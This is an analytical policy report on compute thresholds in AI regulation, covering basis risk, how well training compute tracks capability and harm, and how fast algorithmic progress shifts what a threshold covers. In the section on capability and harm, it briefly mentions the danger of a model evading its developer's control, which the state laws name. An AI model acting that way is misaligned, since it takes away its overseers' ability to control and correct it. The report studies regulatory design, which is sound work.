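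In an invented example, five equally capable models are trained with 3 × 10^24, 8 × 10^24, 2 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Five models are too few for percentiles, so the spread here is the ratio of the highest figure to the lowest, which is 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. Two of the models fall below the European threshold of 10^25 and three fall above it. If equally capable models are equally hazardous, the threshold must misclassify some of them. It produces two misses if the models are hazardous and three false alarms if they are not. The American threshold of 10^26 would produce four misses or one false alarm.

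The spread therefore shows how inconsistently a threshold treats similar models, but not which kind of error results. Moving the threshold cannot reduce the spread. A regulator could cover all five models by setting the threshold below 3 × 10^24, but that would also cover less capable models whose developers used compute inefficiently.

To say which models are equal, the regulator needs a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Their formula is:

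expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and its slope differs between benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because all the benchmarks share one scale, researchers can compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and updates it regularly. In November 2026 the institute adopted a new statistical method that, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

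The scale reduces each model to one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that combines text and images. Two models with the same number could also differ in the skill a law is meant to address, such as giving advice on pathogens, so a regulator worried about biological weapons should group models by their scores on biology tests where these exist.

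Another method uses regression, so it doesn't need several models with exactly the same score. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) predicted each model's score on a broad knowledge test from its compute, its developer and its release period. They converted the part of the score that these factors didn't explain into an equivalent amount of compute. In their data, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 percent. A model that scores 69 percent when the regression predicts 50 therefore performs as if its developer had used ten times as much compute.

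The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 41-fold by this method, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. A statutory threshold does not adjust for developer or release date, so the spread under one is probably wider. But some of the gap may come from developers who tuned their models for the test.

Errors in the compute figures also add to the measured spread. If outsiders overestimate a model's compute by a factor of two, its figure shifts by 0.3 orders of magnitude. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards that companies could apply consistently, which would reduce these errors.

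### No loss history

An insurer can compare its index with many years of harvests, but regulators have no comparable record of disasters caused by AI models. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls this lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI risks. Regulators therefore cannot use any measure that requires the size of past losses, including the catastrophic performance ratio.

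Calculating the miss rate requires only a label for each model. Similarly, where there are no harvest records, Morsink and colleagues suggest asking farmers which of the past ten years were good and which were bad. They trust farmers to remember this but are reluctant to rely on remembered quantities. Evaluators could label AI models by testing what each can do.

Those labels would be uncertain. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) found no rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous. Evaluators can test a finished model, but they still have to decide how much capability is too much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives such cut-offs for misuse from expected harm, taking into account how a developer releases the model. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, with large uncertainties, but finds that data on biological risks are scarcer. Experts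 have yet to estimate how much AI would help at each stage of making a biological weapon. Researchers may therefore be able to estimate a miss rate for cyberattacks sooner than one for biological weapons.

If the law requires tests only above the threshold, the estimated miss rate will also be too low, because evaluators will find hazardous models mostly where they test. In the 40-model example, a regulator who tested only the 12 models above the threshold would find six hazardous models and no misses. If the regulator also tested a random half of the 28 models below and found two hazardous ones, the raw miss rate would be 2 / 8 = 25 percent. But two in half of those models suggests about four in all 28, which brings the estimate back to 4 / 10 = 40 percent. To correct for this bias, regulators will have to test some models that the law does not cover.

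### Few models and a changing relationship

With only ten hazardous models, four misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To estimate a rate near 40 percent to within ten percentage points, a regulator would need about 90 hazardous models. Pooling models from many developers helps, but less than it would if the models were independent, because developers copy one another's methods and often build several models from the same base. A published miss rate should therefore include the counts used to calculate it.

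The equal-capability spread needs no hazard labels, so it can be calculated from hundreds of models, but each capability group may still be small. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimated how quickly the compute needed for each level of capability had fallen. The estimates were about twofold a year at one level and 30,000-fold a year at a neighbouring level. The post's author still drew a general conclusion about the speed of progress, but did not trust any particular figure.

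A spread measured between percentiles is less sensitive to a single unusual model than one measured between the highest and lowest values. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a high percentile for a similar reason when it estimates the best performance available at each level of compute. The top score depends partly on how many models developers trained at that level.

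More data will not solve the problem if the relationship between compute and hazard keeps changing. Malawi's insurance failed after farmers switched to a faster-growing maize. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a similar failure in American export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, and by the end of 2000 it had raised the limit to 85 billion. Buyers could by then link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

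A miss rate measured in 2026 may be a poor guide to 2028. Repeated measurements would show how quickly the threshold was becoming a worse proxy for risk. To measure the equal-capability spread, a regulator should compare models released within a few months of each other. Otherwise, efficiency gains between older and newer models will widen the spread, and the result will mix basis risk with drift.

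### Developers choose their own compute

The University of Maryland's *Index insurance and basis risk reconsideration* notes that index insurance is protected from moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. A compute threshold lacks this protection. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that developers may game it instead of reducing risk, though Cohere is an AI developer and so has an interest in the question.

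Chipmakers have already responded to a limit in this way. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold the new versions in China until the US government restricted those too a year later.

*Training Compute Thresholds* argues that compute is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a less capable and less risky model. This is true while the methods stay the same, but developers have good reason to look for better ones because compute costs them money with or without regulation, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out. Mertens and colleagues found that a single company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. Compute can therefore be a poor guide to capability even among one developer's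 models, although the data do not show that a company could choose the more efficient result at will.

The miss rate still includes models that escape in this way, but a regulator cannot calculate it from models trained before the law took effect and assume it will stay the same. A cluster of new models just below the threshold would be a warning sign, although developers might also have stopped there to save money.

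### Duties that prevent harm

Legal duties apply before the harm occurs and help only if the tests and safeguards work. They are therefore not in the same units as the loss, so it is not possible to subtract one from the other or calculate a hedge ratio.

It also means that errors do not cancel out. RMS's *The Politics of Basis Risk* (2017) describes a policyholder who is underpaid after one disaster but probably overpaid after the next, so the errors may balance over time. But imposing needless duties on one AI model does not protect against another that the law has missed.

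Clarke's result about very cautious buyers does not apply to thresholds either. A farmer whose policy fails to pay out has still paid the premium and is worse off than without insurance. When a threshold misses a dangerous model, the public is usually no worse off than if there were no law. The exception is when people trust the law to find dangerous models and stop looking for them in other ways.

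The closest insurance equivalent to a compute threshold may be a policy that pays out before the loss. Morsink and colleagues describe livestock cover that pays at the start of a drought so that herders can keep their animals alive. They suggest comparing its payouts with what herders need to spend rather than with livestock deaths, since few animals will die if the policy works. Harris and Cardenes (2020), in *Basis Risk in Disaster Risk Financing for Humanitarian Action*, consider basis risk in aid financing, which also aims to do more than repay losses.

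Regulators would face the same difficulty in counting false alarms. If a developer finds a dangerous ability and removes it because of the law, the released model will look like a false alarm. Evaluators should therefore label models by what they could do before any safeguards were added.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds may object that this standard is too demanding for a first filter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

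Suppose evaluators test the 12 of the 40 invented models that are above the threshold. They correctly identify five of the six hazardous models and clear five of the six others. The false-alarm rate drops from 20 percent to 1 / 30, or about 3 percent. The miss rate rises from 40 to 50 percent, because the evaluators overlook one hazardous model and never test the four below the threshold. Even perfect tests could not bring the miss rate below 40 percent unless the regulator had another way to select models.

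In the EU, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If it designated two of the four missed models in the example, the share of hazardous models that never reached the evaluators would fall from 40 to 20 percent.

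## How closely does training compute track capability and harm?

Training compute is a good guide to language models' general ability when the models differ greatly in compute, but a poor one when they differ only a little. It is less reliable for any particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. The harm a skill causes also depends on who can use the model and what obstacles they face, neither of which training compute measures.

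### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, and is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, averaged over the whole text. Even an ideal model would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

*Scaling laws* are formulas for how loss falls as compute grows, which researchers fit to a series of training runs. A simple version is:

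loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

The constants A and α depend on the model's design and its data. Suppose the floor is 1.70, α is 0.15, and a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train has a loss of 2.00. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71:

| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.00 | 13.5% |
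| 10^25 FLOP | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.85 | 15.7% |

This regularity lets developers forecast the loss of an expensive training run from several cheap ones. A regulator needs to know whether the model can help someone break into a bank or grow a pathogen, and a rise from 13.5 to 15.7 percent does not show whether it can. Loss is an average over every token, including commas and football results, while a dangerous skill may depend on very few of them.

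Skills can also appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task in 8 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 61 percent. *Training Compute Thresholds* attributes some apparent jumps in ability to tests that hide gradual progress because they count only exact success, which is often what people care about. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although for some of these the usual pattern returned with further scaling.

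A scaling law also holds only for one way of building a model. Different data and designs give different constants, so the same number of FLOP can produce models with different abilities. How much this matters for regulation was disputed in 2024.

### The dispute of 2024

Heim and Koessler, who recommended compute thresholds as a first filter, argued that regulators face a trade-off between measures that are easy to check and measures that track risk closely. They thought cruder measures should trigger duties that are cheaper and easier to reverse. They acknowledged that a new approach to AI could break the relationship between compute and risk, but expected any change to be gradual.

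Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Cohere's summary of her argument lists ways to improve a model without a matching increase in compute, including cleaner data, fine-tuning and new architectures. In its examples of small models beating much larger ones, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B.

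These examples are weaker evidence than they look because they compare parameter counts rather than training compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough tokens. They also compare newer models with older ones, so they do not separate differences between models from general progress over time. They show that size is an unreliable guide to capability across generations, but not how much capability varies among models of the same date and training compute.

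Both sides agreed that compute was imperfect, so the main question was which models a threshold has to catch. If the aim is to examine a dangerous ability when it first appears, the most capable models need to be the ones that use the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds from later in 2024, argued that frontier language models had always used the most. Hooker's small models are a serious problem if the aim is to cover every model with that ability, because models trained with less compute reach the same level later.

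Epoch AI's 2025 article *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, gives each side of the debate some support. It described compute as a reasonable proxy for capability when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. The article found that the proxy had been "steadily breaking down" as developers turned to other methods, but still predicted that frontier capabilities would come from companies' largest compute budgets.

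*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group advising Governor Newsom, concluded that compute should not be used alone and works best as a first filter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argued that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves. Neither measured how much models with similar compute differ.

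### How much models differ at the same compute

The largest study of this is by Mertens and colleagues, who compared 809 models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, among four causes:

| Cause | Share of variation, all 809 models |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% |
| Developer | 14% |
| Release period | 7% |
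| Differences between individual models | 47% |

For 122 models from ten major developers, the share due to compute was higher, at 45 percent. The corresponding correlations are about 0.57 for all models and 0.67 for the major developers' models. In the terms Shenoy and Korb use for crops, the basis risk between compute and this one measure of ability is 0.68 and 0.55, respectively.

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They get this figure by breaking down the scores of two models, the best at the start of the period and the best at the end, so it does not measure how much of the variation among frontier models is due to compute. Llama 2 70B scored 30 percent, and GPT-4.5 scored 85 percent with an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. With a gap that large, the effect of compute far outweighs every other cause. The result supports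 the view that the highest scores have needed very large training runs, but it does not help a regulator rank two frontier models with similar compute.

After allowing for developer and release period, a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency remains. If the remaining differences follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.63 orders of magnitude. This is enough to calculate how often the model with more compute gets the higher score when both models come from the same developer and period. The last column repeats the calculation for a mathematics test, on which the gap was 186-fold.

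| Ratio of compute | Larger run scores higher on broad knowledge | Larger run scores higher on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 59% |
| 3 | 70% | 65% |
| 10 | 87% | 79% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% |

A threshold therefore separates models well when they lie far on either side of it, but does little better than chance when they lie close to it. The EU and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so a model at the American threshold would outscore one at the EU threshold in about 87 percent of such pairs. The prediction would usually be less reliable for models from two different developers.

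The relationship may also be weaker among large models, the ones that thresholds are meant to sort. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute raised a score from 50 to 61 percent, compared with 50 to 75 percent among the smaller half. Part of this difference could be an artefact. Companies rarely publish compute figures for their largest closed models, so the data rely on outside estimates, and errors in those estimates make any real relationship look weaker.

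How well a compute threshold works as a first filter depends less on the average model below it than on the best one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimated the best models' performance from about 7,000 model versions, using the score that only 2 percent of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, that score was 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 42 percent on a set of hard science questions.

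On four of the six tests, ceilings fitted to older models held for the next generation, with errors below two percentage points. Models with little compute therefore rarely do exceptionally well on those tests, which supports using compute thresholds. On mathematics, however, newer models kept exceeding the old ceiling. Accounting for compute also improved the estimates only modestly, reducing the average error for new models by about a fifth compared with a single ceiling that ignored compute.

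*A broader scale.* Any single test can mislead, so Ho and colleagues set compute against the capability scale that they built from 38 benchmarks. Within a family of models that share a design and data, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, so ten times the compute added 0.168 × ln(10) = 0.39 points. To interpret these points, Ho and colleagues compared them with *time horizons*, which the research organisation METR uses to measure how long a task, timed by how long it takes people, a model can complete at a given success rate. The scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, a correlation of about 0.92. By their formula, a gain of 0.39 points multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.39), or about four. The values of k for the three families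 ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the multiple could be anywhere from about three to more than five.

That is the effect of compute when everything else stays the same, but other things differ across companies. In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and smaller o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were released within weeks of each other. GPT-4.5 had enormous estimated compute but scored lowest on the scale of Ho and colleagues, at 2.09, compared with 2.22 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.29 for o3-mini. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini corresponds to a time horizon about twice as long for o3-mini. The two higher-scoring models had extra training in working through problems step by step.

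Models of that kind are largely missing from the statistics. Mertens and colleagues left them out because the data did not capture all the compute they use. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (2025) found the trend in its title but had no compute estimates for many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1. The measured correlations therefore describe an older kind of model better than today's leading kind, and they may overstate how closely compute now tracks capability.

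### General ability and particular skills

The harms covered by the state laws come from particular skills, so general ability is itself a proxy for the risk. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 tests rank the same models and reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, but a correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half of the variance in rankings unexplained.

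Compute seems to drive the part of capability that is shared across tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reduced the scores on six tests to a few underlying factors. Three of them accounted for about 95 percent of the variance, and only the first rose clearly with compute. The others describe how models differ in their strengths, and more compute did not reliably raise or lower them. For example, the best models with 13 billion parameters eventually reached about 94 percent on a hard mathematics test but only 52 percent on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. A regulator who looked only at size would have estimated their knowledge roughly correctly but badly misjudged their mathematical ability.

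A high score for general ability does not guarantee competence at a particular job either. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capability scale.

The relationship does not hold across different types of model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that models for text, images and other kinds of data use very different amounts of compute. A protein-design model may be far better at designing proteins than a chatbot trained with a thousand times as much compute, but it would score nothing on a test of general knowledge. The correlations above all come from language models, so they do not support a single threshold for every type of model. President Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold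 for biological models, while the laws now in force leave out specialised models.

### From capability to harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute as a proxy one step further removed from risk. Whether a capability leads to harm depends mostly on people and institutions.

Suppose 100 people want to use a model in an attack, and using it would raise each one's chance of success by one percentage point. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and its safeguards block 95 of them, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. If the developer instead publishes the *weights*, the values of the model's parameters, anyone can run a copy and remove the safeguards. If 80 of the 100 people manage to do so, the expected number is 80 × 0.01 = 0.8, which is 16 times as high even though the model and the FLOP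 used to train it are the same.

The numbers are invented, but the main objection in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is similar. The working group argued that compute is a weak guide to risk partly because it leaves out how developers distribute their models and how widely people and businesses use them. Some developers publish everything, some allow no outside access, and others fall in between. The working group found that open models benefit research, competition and privacy but may be easier for malicious people to misuse.

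Harm also depends on how widely a model is used. An error that may harm nobody when a few researchers use the model could affect millions of people if the model screens job applicants across a country. Heim and Koessler argue that compute indirectly reflects some of this effect, because more capable models tend to attract more users, who rely on them more heavily. But more capable models may also be more accurate and harder to trick, which reduces the risk of accidents. Heim and Koessler found no data showing which effect is larger.

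The importance of adoption depends on the harm that a law names. One skilled attacker may be enough to cause the mass casualties that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover, so the number of ordinary users is a poor measure of that danger. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach, so leaving users out of the index creates more basis risk for the EU than for the three states.

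A model could also cause harm without a malicious user, for instance by evading its developer's control. All three state laws name this danger, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. *Propensity Inference* (2026) examined how much strategic factors in a model's situation explained its behaviour, and whether they mattered more for more capable models. It found no strong trend, whether capability was measured by time horizon or on Epoch AI's capability scale. This is a single measure of tendency, so it cannot rule out a link. But if tendencies do not track capability, training compute does not track them either.

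The rest of the risk lies outside the model. Heim and Koessler list three factors:

- how many malicious people there are, and how able and willing they are to use AI
- whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders
- how well a society's institutions cope with attacks and emergencies

A model that finds software flaws is an example of the second. It is dangerous if criminals find the flaws first, and useful if the software's maintainers do. Any of these factors can change after a model's release without changing its training compute. For example, a hospital network that patches its systems is safer from every model, but a threshold in FLOP does not reflect that improvement.

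Researchers have far less data on how capability leads to harm than on how compute leads to capability. Severe harms are rare, and even ordinary use is hard to observe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2024 transparency index in which AI developers scored an average of 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects on the economy and society. The report suggests that companies that host models could publish regular figures on downloads and queries. For open models, these figures may be the only practical source of data on use, because the developer often doesn't know who is running them.

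### Harms that thresholds were never meant to track

Some criticism of compute thresholds concerns harms that their defenders would leave to other rules. Even a very small model can lead to discrimination if an employer uses it to choose staff. Heim and Koessler would regulate such cases by how people use AI, as the EU does with its separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education. They would address copyright and privacy breaches through duties that apply to every general-purpose model, whatever its compute. Transformer lists racial bias and sexual images made without the subject's consent among other problems that thresholds suit poorly.

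If a law targets mass casualties, its threshold does not fail by leaving out a small model that produces such images. Cohere makes a related objection that is harder to dismiss. It says a focus on large models may draw attention and staff away from harms that are already happening. This drawback of the policy would remain even if compute tracked catastrophic risk perfectly.

The distinction is less clear in the EU. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights if the harm can spread at scale. Discrimination by a model that thousands of employers rely on might therefore count as a systemic risk, while discrimination by one employer's small model would not.

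### How reliable is the whole chain?

The correlations for each step can be used to estimate roughly how often a threshold would catch the models that matter. Among major developers' models, compute has a correlation of 0.67 with general ability. If general ability has a correlation of 0.73 with a particular skill, and compute affects that skill only through general ability, then compute's correlation with the skill is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Compute would then explain about 24 percent of the variance in the skill.

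No comparable figure exists for the step from skill to harm, so the table uses a high value of 0.8 and a low value of 0.3. The last column shows the share of the top tenth of models on each measure that a threshold would catch if it covered the tenth of models with the most compute. This calculation assumes normal distributions.

| What the threshold is meant to find | Correlation with compute | Share of the top tenth caught |
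|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.67 | 44% |
| A particular skill | 0.49 | 32% |
| Harm, if skill and harm are closely related | 0.39 | 26% |
| Harm, if they are loosely related | 0.15 | 15% |
| Anything unrelated to compute | 0 | 10% |

On these assumptions, a threshold would find the models with the most dangerous skill about three times as often as chance, but would still miss two-thirds of them. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

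The estimate for skills could be wrong in either direction. It combines correlations from different sets of models, and the underlying tests measure knowledge, reasoning and coding more than the ability to make weapons. It may understate how well compute tracks skills at the very top of the range, because the normal distribution does not reflect evidence that record scores have needed record amounts of compute. For current models, it may overstate the relationship, because most of the data predate the training methods that let o3-mini overtake GPT-4.5.

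The range for harm is wider, and better model tests would narrow it only partly. A regulator would also need to know who has access to each model, how many people use it and how well its safeguards hold.

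## How fast does algorithmic progress change what a threshold covers?

A fixed compute threshold covers different capabilities each year, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. This change in coverage is *drift*. Published estimates of its speed differ so widely that a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP might take anywhere from 5 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. Developers are also buying more compute, which puts more models above the threshold. More efficient training tends to produce misses, and larger training runs can produce false alarms. The balance between them depends on whether a model is hazardous because it has a fixed set of dangerous skills or because it is ahead of other models and society's defences.

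Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year. If the capability takes C FLOP today, then:

compute needed after t years = C / a^t

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a capability by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, will need about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. That is also below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the yearly factor is 10, the capability will need 10^23 FLOP after three years.

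A compute threshold faces a change like Malawi's switch of maize every year, so a regulator needs to know a.

### Estimating the rate

The usual starting point is a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Ho's team fitted a scaling law to hundreds of models, in which parameters and training data become more productive with each calendar year:

loss = floor + A / (parameters × p)^α + B / (tokens × d)^β

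The multipliers p and d grow exponentially with the model's date, so a 2023 model performs like an older one with more parameters and data. Their combined growth implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell to about a third each year.

The formula gives every developer the same p and d in a given year, although some have better methods than others. If the developers with better methods also buy more compute, the fit can attribute the effect of one advantage to the other. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review from Epoch AI, Ho reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate, and accepts that this criticism may be devastating. With updated data, the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The original study also covered only pre-training.

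Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* uses newer models and a simpler method. Scher took several scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line fitted through those models shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across the scores was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgement of the data was 57-fold.

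This method needs no assumption about how compute produces capability, but each line is based on only a few models, so one bad compute estimate can determine its slope. Newer models may also have been tuned more for the benchmarks. Scher tested reasoning models at their highest effort, so part of the measured reduction in training compute is offset by the extra compute needed to run them.

One critic suspected that the result was due to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. Even so, the critic's forecast for the following year, a fall of about 13-fold, was close to Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

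Scher calls this *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly anyone can match a capability with less compute after someone first reaches it. It may be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the capability is achievable and can train on the leading models' outputs. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for counting misses, since a dangerous model below the threshold is a miss whether or not its developer benefited from others' work.

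Ho and colleagues made a third estimate from their capability scale and the average slope of 0.168 for Meta's Llama models. Frontier models gained 0.297 points a year that compute did not explain. To gain those points from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply it by:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very sensitive to the slope of 0.168, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one, and the full range runs from no fall to a 50-fold one.

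Their result also applies to models just below a fixed threshold. A gain of 0.3 points roughly triples a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. Three years of such yearly gains would multiply the time horizon by nearly 28, even if no developer used more compute.

After reviewing these and other estimates, Ho put the rate at about tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Some published figures agree more closely than that interval suggests, but their agreement is weak evidence because they do not all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three such figures, with halving times between six and eight months. One concerns the compute needed for training, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the price of running models.

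### Gains that depend on scale

Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without particular improvements. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a better one.

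Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels gave a 352-fold saving from the switch to early Transformers alone. A better balance between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale contributed only 2.6. The total saving since 2012 was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, whereas the 2024 study had found 22,000-fold.

This finding limits what the drift formula can predict. Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the old design's compute in small runs and a hundredth in large ones. As training runs grow, a researcher who keeps comparing new models with the old design will measure a larger saving each year, even if nobody has invented anything new. But the compute needed for a capability that the new design has already reached does not fall again. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, models improve by 63 percent a year when compared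 with the LSTM but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. If scale explained all the measured progress, drift would stop until somebody found another design.

Evidence from recent models suggests that drift has continued. Scher compared two Transformers that Alibaba released seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. However, it writes much longer answers, so running it takes more compute, which offsets some of the saving in training. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, left out reinforcement learning, and trained no model with more than about 29 million parameters, so they could not have observed much of what has happened since 2023.

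Better data may explain a large part of the difference. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes experiments that combined each year's public model designs with each year's public training data, from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest designs cut it by 3.7. The measured gain from using both was 1.57-fold a year. The rate at leading companies is probably higher, because the experiments left out synthetic data, private methods and reinforcement learning.

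It matters to regulators whether algorithmic progress saves more compute in large training runs or in small ones. A method that works best in very large runs mainly helps companies that are already above the threshold. Careful data selection may help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text, and it is savings in small runs that let hazardous models stay below the threshold.

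For a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP, the estimates have these consequences:

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57-fold | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 years |
| Ho's 2024 study | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
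| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10^23 | 1 year |
| Scher's median | 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| Scher's weighted average | about 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The two lowest figures leave out most of the methods developers have relied on since 2023, and the highest depends on a few very steep trend lines. A rate between 5-fold and 20-fold a year seems most plausible for current models. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability falls from the American threshold to below the European one in about nine to 17 months.

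The three-year figures are less certain because they assume the rate stays the same. Ho points out that tenfold progress in each of the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a millionfold gain, and the differences in their design seem too small to explain that.

### When AI systems do the research

The estimates so far describe progress that people made, mostly without much help from AI, but that is changing. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

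If AI speeds up research, the rate of algorithmic progress will increase. Suppose compute requirements fall threefold in the first year and the pace of progress then doubles each year. Each doubling squares the annual reduction, so requirements fall 3-fold, then 9-fold, then 81-fold, or 2,187-fold in total. After three years, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 4.6 × 10^22, compared with 3.7 × 10^24 if the pace had stayed at threefold a year.

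Researchers disagree about whether such an acceleration could sustain itself without more hardware. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated the process many times with different assumptions, and the acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The current rate of efficiency progress contributed more uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. The central value for that rate was about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5, but it mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model, so it is only indirect evidence about the compute needed to train one.

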